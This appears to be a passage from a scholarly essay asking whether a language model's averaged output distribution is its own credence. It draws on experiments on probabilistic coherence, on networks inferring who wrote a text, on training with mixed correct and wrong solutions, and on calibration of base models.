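A second finding fits the idea that the probabilities concern text. Every dog is a mammal, so a coherent credence that a golden retriever is a mammal must be at least as high as the credence that it is a dog. The smallest Gemma model did better than chance on 80% of such items, but the largest did so on only 45%, and the other model families also tended to get worse with size. The larger models gave more probability to the specific word and less to the general one, probably because people call a golden retriever a dog far more often than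 a mammal, and larger models are better at predicting what people write. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that the larger models reason worse. If this explanation is right, the models became less coherent because they got better at predicting text, which is what they were pretrained to do.

### Tests on models with further training

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied what amounts to the normalised principle to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, using its chat format. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For example, one sentence might entail another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked the model whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

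The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the pairs, the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for both statements. When the label was "entailment", it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label was correct and only 0.42 to the statement that it was not. When Li and colleagues had the model write out its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122, and the model accepted both statements more often than it rejected both. They conclude that some of the incoherence comes from the method of extracting a probability rather than from the model's underlying judgment. Jev, a commercial system trained to output probabilities for decisions, had an error of only 0.064.

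Qwen's error on the entailment items correlated at 0.45 with the amount of disagreement among a hundred human annotators. The formula for two kinds of author predicts something like this, because in it the error is proportional to the gap between their credences. But items on which people disagree are also harder, and that alone might explain the correlation. The mixture account could also explain the double "no" if people mostly ask "Is it true that …?" about claims that turn out to be false, but a general bias towards "no" is a simpler explanation.

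Matta and colleagues asked whether any single probability function could fit a model's confidences. They sampled 16 answers to each question from their main model, a Qwen model trained to reason before it answers, and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. Some questions needed two steps, as in "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Anyone who can answer this can also answer "Where was David Fincher born?", so a coherent believer should be at least as confident about the second question. The model was less confident about the easier question than about the harder one 31% of the time. Rewording a question changed the model's confidence by 0.163 on average.

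The small number of samples may explain some of the violations. Matta and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates the lead of the most likely answer, so each answer's share of the samples doesn't match its probability at the temperature that Keeling and Street recommend. Matta and colleagues allow that the violations could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that its sampled answers don't reflect its beliefs. Someone who identifies a model's credences with its output distribution can use the second explanation only to the extent that the temperature and the sample size distorted the results.

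Other tests use the probabilities that models give when asked for a forecast or a judgment. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about events drawn from stock returns, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which could become ten times worse when they added irrelevant details to the prompt. For a base model, such details would be relevant, because they are evidence about who is writing.

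*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which the author mixture also uses. The law requires the probability of an event to equal its average probability over the possible hidden circumstances, weighted by how likely each is. The most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 4.5. Longer reasoning was not associated with less incoherence, and when a model was persistently incoherent on an item, its answer was more likely to be wrong.

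The reverse does not follow, since coherent answers can be wrong or uninformative. As Li and colleagues point out, a system that gave every label a probability of 1/3 would pass all their tests without reading the items. A base model would also pass if every author in its training text shared the same misconception, because changing the author weights could not then change its answer.

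## Whether trained models reproduce their authors' disagreements

The case for the view and the main objection to it both assume that a base model's output matches the mix of authors in its training text. Supporters rely on this assumption when they say that the author weights come from training and not from a researcher's preferences, as do critics when they attribute part of the probability of "no" to sceptics and jokers. Real networks could deviate from this mix, and it matters whether the deviations make their output more accurate.

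### Mixtures on paper and in the network

We can write any probability distribution as a mixture, so the author mixture formula fits every possible model, and its fit is no evidence of how a model works. In the worked example, 0.779 was the average over three kinds of author. The average would be the same if 77.9% of authors always wrote "yes" and the rest always wrote "no", or if every author wrote "yes" 77.9% of the time.

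Longer texts are more informative because people who deny the landings also tend to write about faked photographs, and a good predictor has to give the combination a high probability. But the formula would still describe only the output. Testing whether a trained network works like an author mixture requires checking separately that its probabilities match how often authors write each thing, and that something in its internal activity represents the kind of author and affects what it predicts. A giant table of word counts would match the frequencies without representing authors, and a network that identified authors perfectly could still exaggerate the majority's share.

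### Evidence that networks represent authors

Andreas trained a small network on an imaginary encyclopedia, and it did well on both tests. Its articles roughly reproduced the mix of authors, and its internal state showed which kind of author was writing. To check that the network used this information, Andreas set its starting state to the average state for articles by the first kind of author. It then wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time. The network was an LSTM, an older design that transformers have replaced in nearly all language models.

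Later experiments found the same thing in transformers. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence tracks the probability of each hidden state, and plotting these probabilities for every possible sequence produces a fractal. A linear readout of the transformer's internal activity recovered nearly the same fractal. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) similarly found an approximate Bayesian posterior over a hidden cause inside small transformers, including in contexts that did not appear in training.

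Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, explain why next-token training leads a model to infer the source of the text it is reading. If the training text comes from several separate sources, each token is evidence about the text's source, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by using that evidence. They calculated in advance how fast the loss should fall across a sequence, and their small transformers converged on the predicted curves.

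They also point out that a predictor must store more than its next-token probabilities. Suppose one forum comment comes from either a firm believer in the landings or a firm sceptic, with equal probability, and another comes from someone who has no idea whether they happened. "Yes" might have a probability of 0.5 in both. But if the first commenter writes "yes", the rest of the comment will probably defend the landings, while the second commenter may change sides in the next sentence. A good predictor therefore needs different internal states for the two comments, even though its averaged output is the same.

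In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested how closely trained transformers match the ideal average. They compared the transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows what kinds of source exist and how common each is, but must infer which one it is reading. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. On new sequences of 256 tosses from the 0.2 or 0.8 coins, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

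In a harder test, three families of sources each supplied a third of the training sequences. After four tokens, the larger transformers were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal average over the three families. The match was worse when the sources had structure that was hard to discover, and only eight-layer networks with extra training came close to the ideal. Feder and Urbanke also tried a source from outside the training families. Like the Bayesian predictor, the transformer continued to treat it as a familiar source, and it incurred almost exactly the same penalty. By analogy, a base model would treat an author unlike any in its training text as a blend of the authors it was trained on.

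The clearest evidence from human authors comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games, without the players' ratings. A probe of the larger network's internal activity still distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy. A probe of an untrained network reached 69.3%, so some of this information is easy to read from the moves, but training added a good deal.

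Karvonen then pushed the network's activity toward strong play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the network could play better than its output had shown. Karvonen suggests that it had predicted more poor moves because the random ones resembled poor players' moves. In games from the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

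Networks may represent an author's truthfulness in much the same way. Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that language models group authors with shared features into truthful and untruthful personas. Style could reveal which group an author belongs to, so Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a toy language without stylistic cues. Each text contained two statements, which were either both true or both random. A small transformer memorised the true statements within about 1,000 training steps, and at first it predicted a true second statement even after a false one. After about 7,500 steps, its internal activity began to separate true texts from false ones, and it stopped predicting a true second statement when the first was false.

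Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a base model trained on ordinary text. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct ending by a factor of 4.55. Shifting the model's activity from "false" towards "true" tended to raise that probability again. As with the chess player, the network had information about the right answer but gave that answer less probability because of who seemed to be writing.

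A network can also represent something about an author that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models on German texts written by people and by AI systems. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well. The models' answers to prompts about who had written a text did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of words also separated the texts, so the probes may have picked up differences in wording rather than a concept of AI authorship.

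### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

A model can represent its authors and still get their proportions wrong. Betz and Richardson's networks showed signs of this, since they were mostly more confident than their authors' votes warranted. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly tested whether such departures favour the truth.

Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems and put each into the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In the other, they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then trained small transformers from scratch and measured

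share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)),

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that simply matches the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. The results were as follows.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Correct share, consistent false rule |
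|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct solution nine percentage points more probability than its frequency warrants when the errors are random. Smaller networks assign some probability to solutions that never occurred, so their low figures do not show a preference for errors. Even after training on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest network gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second set of texts, in which each problem appeared in either a correct or a wrong version, the preference for correct solutions appeared at 12 million parameters and above.

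Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure, is the percentage of problems on which a model rates the correct solution above one particular wrong one. It makes the preference look much stronger. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among 12 possible mistakes. Pairwise accuracy is then 100%, because each mistake gets only about 0.042. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct share stayed at about 48%.

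Authors who are wrong often make different mistakes, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even if half the authors are wrong. Lowering the temperature then makes the correct answer more likely to be sampled. In the example with 12 mistakes, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the correct solution from 0.5 to 0.92. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model that copies a mix of experts exactly cannot outperform the best of them, but that sampling from it at a low temperature can, because this works like a majority vote. A model may therefore have copied its authors' disagreements faithfully even if its sampled answers are better than theirs.

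The nine extra points, by contrast, are a departure in the distribution itself, and by the standard of training they are a mistake. If half the solutions are wrong, a model that assigns a 59% probability to a solution being right has an expected log loss of 0.710 on the choice between right and wrong, compared with 0.693 for one that assigns 50%. Krestnikov originally explained the preference by proposing that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress. Two experiments designed to show this turned out to measure how probability is split among different mistakes, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim. The cause of the preference is still unknown.

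### Errors that follow a rule

The preference disappears when the errors consistently follow a false rule. The shares in the table's last column are slightly below 50%, which Krestnikov attributes to the wrong solutions being a little shorter, since shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares are 46.7% to 49.3%.

Models also rate a consistent falsehood above the truth if enough people write it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models rated the wrong solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule. Pairwise figures are reliable here because each problem has only one wrong solution. Random errors have much less effect. When there were four of them for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared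 with the 20% it would get from frequency alone.

Krestnikov's learnable-selector test covers cases in between. Every problem again had about 17 possible wrong solutions, but a simple feature of the problem determined which one appeared in the text. For example, the answer might be too high by one amount if a certain number in the problem ended in 3, and by another amount if it ended in 7. In networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 55% to 57% when the choice of error was random and 43% to 45% when it followed a pattern the network could learn. When the pattern was too complicated for the network to learn, the share was again above 50%. This suggests that a network is more likely to reproduce an error if it can learn to predict it.

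The test does not show that the networks came to prefer the false answers. In a network of 474 million parameters, the correct solution still got 65.1% when compared only with the error that the pattern selected. The lower share could mean that the network moved towards the false system or simply that it became less sure of the right answer, and Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell which. One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception to the finding about consistent rules. It left the correct solution with 55.6%, and nobody has explained why.

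All these networks are tiny by current standards, and in mathematics one can list every mistake the generator could make, which is impossible for most ordinary text. Krestnikov tested one consistent falsehood on Wikipedia by replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on, in half of the training paragraphs. The models rated the original paragraph above the altered one 46% to 49% of the time. But a model trained on the whole web would have much more evidence about where Paris is, so a real falsehood would have to agree with far more text to be rated as highly.

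### Whether models give more weight to reliable sources

Models might also discount some authors altogether. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues continued next-token training of a base model with 2.8 billion parameters on texts that gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A random string marked each text as coming from one of two sources. Other texts contained questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the first source and never with the second.

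The researchers then trained the model on new aliases from both sources, without any questions. In tests, the model relied more on what it had learned from the first source. The difference was small but consistent, and it was greater in larger models. Yet the model had learned to predict the two sources' texts equally well, so a network can reproduce two statements equally well and still rely on one more than the other elsewhere.

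When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with aliases from a source it had not seen before than with those from the reliable source. The researchers could not explain this result, which doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of writing style by training Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had one set of facts in the style of a newspaper and a conflicting set in the style of a novel, and the two appeared equally often. The model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability 63.9% of the time. It did so even when the test sentence was in the style of a novel (64.8%), so it was not just matching styles. The splitting problem does not arise, since there was one version on each side. But the score counts how often the newspaper's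 version was more probable, not by how much, so it could reflect many small differences.

The researchers also found that the preference comes from the model having learned to favour texts that agree with other texts. When they added texts that agreed with the novels nine times as often as with the newspapers, the preference shifted to the novels. Agreement with other texts is a good guide to the truth only if those texts are mostly right.

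Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a related effect for text that is merely useless. They mixed biographies that the model saw 100 times each with seven times as much text about people who rarely reappeared. This cut the amount the model could learn from the useful biographies by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography, as one might add "wikipedia.org" to an article, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The model learned to use the token without being told that it marked quality. But the useless text contained no contradictions, so the model had learned which source repeats its claims, and a source can also repeat false claims.

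Source labels also help models learn from real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens, with each page's web address placed before its text, matched the test results of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Adding quality scores made no noticeable difference, although *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that sufficiently fine-grained scores do help. The model may learn faster with addresses because it treats some sites as more reliable, or just because an address makes a page's style and subject easier to predict.

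Models are worse at using information about reliability given in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told Gemma and Qwen models which of four answers some predictor had chosen, and how often that predictor was right. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer even at 25%, where the tip gives no information, and at 0%, where it rules the answer out. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model consistently preferred reliable sources to unreliable ones when the two conflicted, though models trained to reason before answering did better. These tests mostly used models with further training, so they are weak evidence about the author weights in a base model. They do show that a model told how reliable a source is may not weigh it accordingly.

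### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, provided early evidence that models copy shared mistakes. It consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models were better at predicting what people write.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 on the test. But this model had further training after pretraining and could consult retrieved documents, and the test's questions and answers have been on the web for five years. Its score shows that developers can get a system to avoid popular misconceptions, but not whether a base model's average does so. Krestnikov's consistent false rules are a cleaner test of that, because the experimenter knows exactly how often each answer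 appears.

### How far the average is a census

In each of the experiments on random errors, sources and styles, claims that appeared equally often in training ended up with different probabilities or different influence on the model's answers. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the averaged distribution only tallies what people write. Supporters of the view that the distribution is the model's own credence can fairly say that networks do more than count how often claims appear.

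However, the amounts are small. A person who had learned arithmetic and saw that half the solutions contained random mistakes would be almost certain of the correct ones. The largest network in Krestnikov's main experiment was able to learn the arithmetic, as its 99.7% on error-free text suggests. But after training on the mixed text, it gave the correct solutions a probability of only 59%, which is much closer to the 50% of solutions that were correct in that text than to near-certainty.

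If half of all the texts someone has read follow one rule and half follow another, and they have no other evidence, a credence of about 50% in each is reasonable. So the network's failure to find the true rule when both rules are consistent is not a problem for the view that its averaged distribution is its credence. The result does support the objection's claim about popular falsehoods that agree with one another, such as a conspiracy theory with a large literature. Training does not remove these from the average merely because they are false, and the more often people write them, the more probability they get.

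The evidence for Andreas's position, that beliefs belong only to the simulated authors, is mixed. Networks do infer who is writing, as he argued. But the chess network could choose better moves than it normally did after a random opening, and Llama-3-8B gave correct endings more probability after researchers shifted its activity towards "true". Both networks seem to contain information that does not belong to the author they are imitating, and reading their output alone would not have revealed it.

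## How often the average is right

Base models reproduce much of the disagreement among the people who wrote their training text, but the probabilities they give to answers are often well calibrated. This calibration is the best evidence that the averaged distribution is the model's own credence. When researchers give base models exam questions, about 70% of the answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct, and other probabilities match the share of correct answers about as closely. A supporter can argue that a forecast of what people write would be a less reliable guide to the facts.

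### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take the standard of calibration from the statistician Philip Dawid, who applied it to weather forecasters. A language model is calibrated to text if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives probability *p* are the ones authors wrote, and calibrated to truth if a fraction *p* of those answers are correct.

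The two can come apart only where authors write wrong answers. Suppose that each question has one correct answer, and take all the questions on which a model gives some answer a probability of 0.8. If that answer is correct but the author didn't write it, or the author wrote it but it isn't correct, then the author got the question wrong. So

|share correct − share written| ≤ *e*,

where *e* is the share of these questions that authors got wrong. If an answer key has mistakes on 2% of them, a model that is calibrated to text will be right between 78% and 82% of the time. If the questions come from a forum where 40% of the replies are wrong, it could be right as little as 40% of the time.

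Exam questions are therefore a favourable case, because the next token in an answer key is nearly always the right answer. Researchers also tend to begin the prompt with several solved questions, which makes the kind of text even clearer. But such a prompt specifies an author who has the answers. In the Moon example, suppose an exam format gave encyclopedic writers a weight of 0.98, sceptics 0.005, and jokers and novelists 0.015. The probability of "yes" would rise from 0.779 to 0.979. Good calibration on exams is evidence about the 0.979 rather than the 0.779 that the view concerns.

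### Early results on multiple-choice questions

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), found that models such as T5 answered many questions correctly but were poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much better calibration in Anthropic's base models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers with letters and measured the probability of each letter. On BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, the largest model's probabilities were close to the rate at which the options were correct. Calibration generally improved with model size, and also when the prompt included solved examples.

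The results depended heavily on the question format. Lettered options avoid one problem for bridge principles, which is that the model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. The largest model was biased against that option, and even twenty solved examples did not help. This is a problem for the view, since someone with a definite credence that Washington was the first president could use it just as well when the alternative is "none of the above". The largest model did better at judging whether a single proposed answer was true or false, although it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

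The large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed the options. One likely reason is that people who include a myth among the options of an exam question usually know it is a myth, so text in this format again tends to come from well-informed authors.

Charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with four options, but was no longer well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained on human ratings, and largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5. The further training had apparently made the model put too much probability on whichever answer it already favored.

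### Open-ended questions

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide the best current evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They tested whether base models are calibrated when the prompt offers no options to choose from. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

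Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. They got fewer answers right but were correspondingly less confident.

This supports the view more than the multiple-choice results do. Each prompt contained five solved questions, so the model was in effect continuing an answer key, and answer keys rarely give different capitals for France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 there, the missing 0.3 must come mainly from the model's lack of information about what the key contains, not from writers who believe in another capital. That lack of information is at least close to being unsure what the capital is.

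Models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. On grade-school mathematics, the base models' most common final answer was almost always correct but made up much less than 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Further training could also worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example conversations, both of which used log loss, were better calibrated than a version that was also trained on preferences between answers.

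### Why log loss produces calibration

Consider all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of *M*, and let *T* be the share of them on which the author wrote that answer. Now multiply the probability of the favourite answer by *s* and rescale so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The expected log loss changes by

log(1 + (s − 1)M) − T log s,

and the derivative of this at *s* = 1 is *M* − *T*. So unless *M* equals *T*, a small adjustment would reduce the loss. For example, if the model gives 0.7 and authors write the favourite answer 60% of the time, its loss on whether they will write it is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces that to 0.673. Kalai and colleagues use a derivative of this kind to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no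 adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

Real training may not find every such improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the easy ones, and argue that this one is easy only if the network can predict its own confidence before it starts to answer. A network can do that for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation it has yet to work out. To test this, they gave several Qwen models a small add-on, trained to predict from the question alone how the model's answers would be distributed. The models were well calibrated where the add-on's predictions were accurate and poorly calibrated elsewhere, which was mostly when they reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues call the full mechanism a conjecture because they have rigorously proved only one step.

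The derivation explains calibration to text. *T* is how often authors write an answer, and the result would be the same if all of them were wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory applies only to questions resembling the training text, and they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, which contains common misconceptions. They also tested only the model's most probable answer. A model can be calibrated on those answers and still divide the remaining probability wrongly, and they consider full calibration over every possible answer too much to expect.

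### Calibrated models that give false answers

A model can be calibrated without containing much information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that base models will make mistakes like this even if their training text contains no errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn these only by reading them, so it can't work out the ones its training text leaves out. The paper estimates how many are missing using a result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a calibrated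 base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They add that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false answers about facts that appear more than once, or about arithmetic.

A supporter of the view can welcome this result. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it should give every date a probability of about 1/365, which is also the sensible credence. On this account, the false answer arises only because a program then samples one date and prints it without its probability.

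That defence works for errors that come from missing text, but not for errors that people wrote down, which Kalai and colleagues treat separately as "garbage in, garbage out". A distribution that gives a widespread misconception a probability of 0.9 does not accurately reflect ignorance, even if it predicts the text perfectly.

### What averaging does to accuracy

Outside exams, writers often disagree, and a perfectly calibrated prediction of their text can then be a bad estimate of the truth, even if nobody is joking or lying. In Wagner and Abend's example of a hundred independent people, the majority's answer was almost certainly right, but the average gave it a probability of only 0.8.

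How far the average is from the right credence depends on how the authors came to agree. Suppose eleven authors each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes/no question, and eight say "yes" and three say "no". If all eleven are independent, a reader who began with no opinion should multiply the odds of "yes" by 7/3 for each "yes" and divide them by 7/3 for each "no". This gives odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and a credence of 0.986. But if the eight all copied the same person, they count as one author against three, so the odds are (3/7)² and the credence should be 0.155. The average is 8/11, or 0.727, in both cases.

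Averaging only people whose own probabilities are reliable doesn't avoid the problem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

A small example shows why. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters have separate instruments that each give the right indication 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each forecaster says 0.8 when her instrument indicates rain and 0.2 when it doesn't, so both are calibrated. When both say 0.8, the average is 0.8 too. But the probability of rain on those days is

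0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94,

because each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks.

Suppose a base model has to continue a diary by one of these forecasters, who each write "rain" with a probability equal to their forecast. The text so far shows that both instruments indicate rain, but not whose diary it is. The model should give "rain" a probability of 0.8, which is right about the next word but 14 percentage points too low about the weather, even though both forecasters are sincere and calibrated. This doesn't conflict with the good results on exam questions, because there a model predicts one answer key rather than several people with different evidence.

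*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be underconfident, staying too close to the overall rate of the event. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), this underconfidence increases with disagreement among the forecasters.

Averaging also lets people who know nothing dilute the opinion of people who know a lot. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert assigns an outcome a probability of 99.9% and another assigns it 50%. The average is about 75%. If the first expert is calibrated, she must have very strong evidence, while the second expert's 50% is no evidence. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each outcome, taking square roots and rescaling gives about 97%, which is more sensible. Log loss trains a base model to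 average instead, because only one of the text's possible writers will write the next word.

Averaging can help when the authors are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that an average may be better calibrated than overconfident individuals. But if the individuals are also much alike, the average may remain overconfident. A shared myth is the extreme case. If nine in ten authors repeat it, the average gives it a probability of 0.9, and adding more authors of the same kind doesn't change that. Krestnikov's networks came close to this extreme when the errors in their training text followed one false rule.

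### Beating the authors at chess

If the majority is right more often than any one author, a model trained on all the authors might do better than any of them. *Transcendence*, which proved that the plain average cannot beat the best expert, tested this possibility with chess. The researchers trained 50-million-parameter networks to predict the moves in online games, excluding games by players above a certain rating.

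At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. The gain came from the low temperature, which makes a network almost always pick its most probable move. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the rate at which it chose the best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. This improved its chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by over five points in some positions. The researchers think that players tend to blunder at a few key moments, each in their own way, so the good move is still the most common choice.

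The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, those players' moves varied less than the moves in the other two sets of games. The researchers suggest that random mistakes roughly account for the difference between a 1,000-rated player and a 1,500-rated player, but not for the difference between a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated player.

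These results support the view less than they seem to. The most probable move in the averaged distribution can be a better choice than any author could make, but picking it requires knowing only which move has the highest probability, not what that probability is. At a temperature of 0.001, a program will play a move with 35% probability almost every time if no other move comes close. Nobody would call the resulting near-certainty the network's credence that the move is best, and the original 35% measures only how often authors would play it.

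The proof about the plain average assumes that every expert is equally likely to comment on every question. On the web, people who know about tides write more about tides than other people do, so the author weights can favour different experts on different subjects. *Transcendence* leaves open whether an average with such weights could beat every individual author. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "skill selection" as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. Taking the weights from training is an advantage if they select the right experts, but the same weights also favour people who write a great deal about a conspiracy.

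### Plain likelihood and the "true" label

The calibration studies ask models questions. Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a bare claim, which is closer to the averaged distribution because no exam format suggests a well-informed author. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compared this measure with a method that uses labels. They tested about 6,000 short English claims on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, along with translations into seven other languages.

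For the labelled method, they measured how probable the claim was after "The following statement is factually true:" and after the same words with "false", and subtracted one log probability from the other. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that the claim is true = [p(claim | "true" label) / p(claim | "false" label)] × prior odds,

provided the model's probabilities after each label match how often true and false claims really take that form. A claim that is ten times as probable after the "true" label would get a credence of 10/11, or 0.91, if true and false claims were equally common to begin with. In practice, Srey and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the claim and averaged over five wordings of the labels, so their scores only approximate this.

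Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. In English, plain log-likelihood scored 0.725 and the contrast between the labels scored 0.778.

So a claim's probability as text is some evidence of whether it is true, as a supporter would expect. But that probability also depends on how common the words are and how often people mention the subject. These affect the probability after both labels, so subtraction removes much of their influence. The better score measures how the probability changes with the kind of text, which the plain average doesn't show.

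The English scores are averages over twelve pairs of Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Srey and colleagues don't report the base models' plain-likelihood score separately, but they do report separate scores for the contrast. Averaged over all eight languages, it scored 0.736 with base models and 0.678 with the instruction-tuned versions without a chat format. The base models scored highest, at 0.782, when the prompt asked whether the claim was true or false and the researchers divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of both answers. This is the normalised bridge principle in a quiz format, so its success again depends on a prompt that suggests a particular kind of author.

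The contrast also requires prior odds. Srey and colleagues assumed that true and false claims were equally common, which was correct for their data. When they changed the proportion of false claims but kept the assumption, the average calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Supplying the correct proportion reduced it to as little as 0.04, although the ranking of the claims stayed the same throughout.

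### What calibration would show about belief

In Hindi, the contrast had an average calibration error of 0.06, the lowest of any language, but its AUROC was 0.58, not much better than guessing. Nearly all its probabilities were close to one half, and about half the claims were true, so the probabilities were well calibrated but gave little information about any particular claim.

Suppose a printed weather table lists, for each date, the share of past years in which it rained. The table is also calibrated as long as the climate is stable, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about tomorrow's weather. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass their minimal test of calibration, even if it contained no information about the language.

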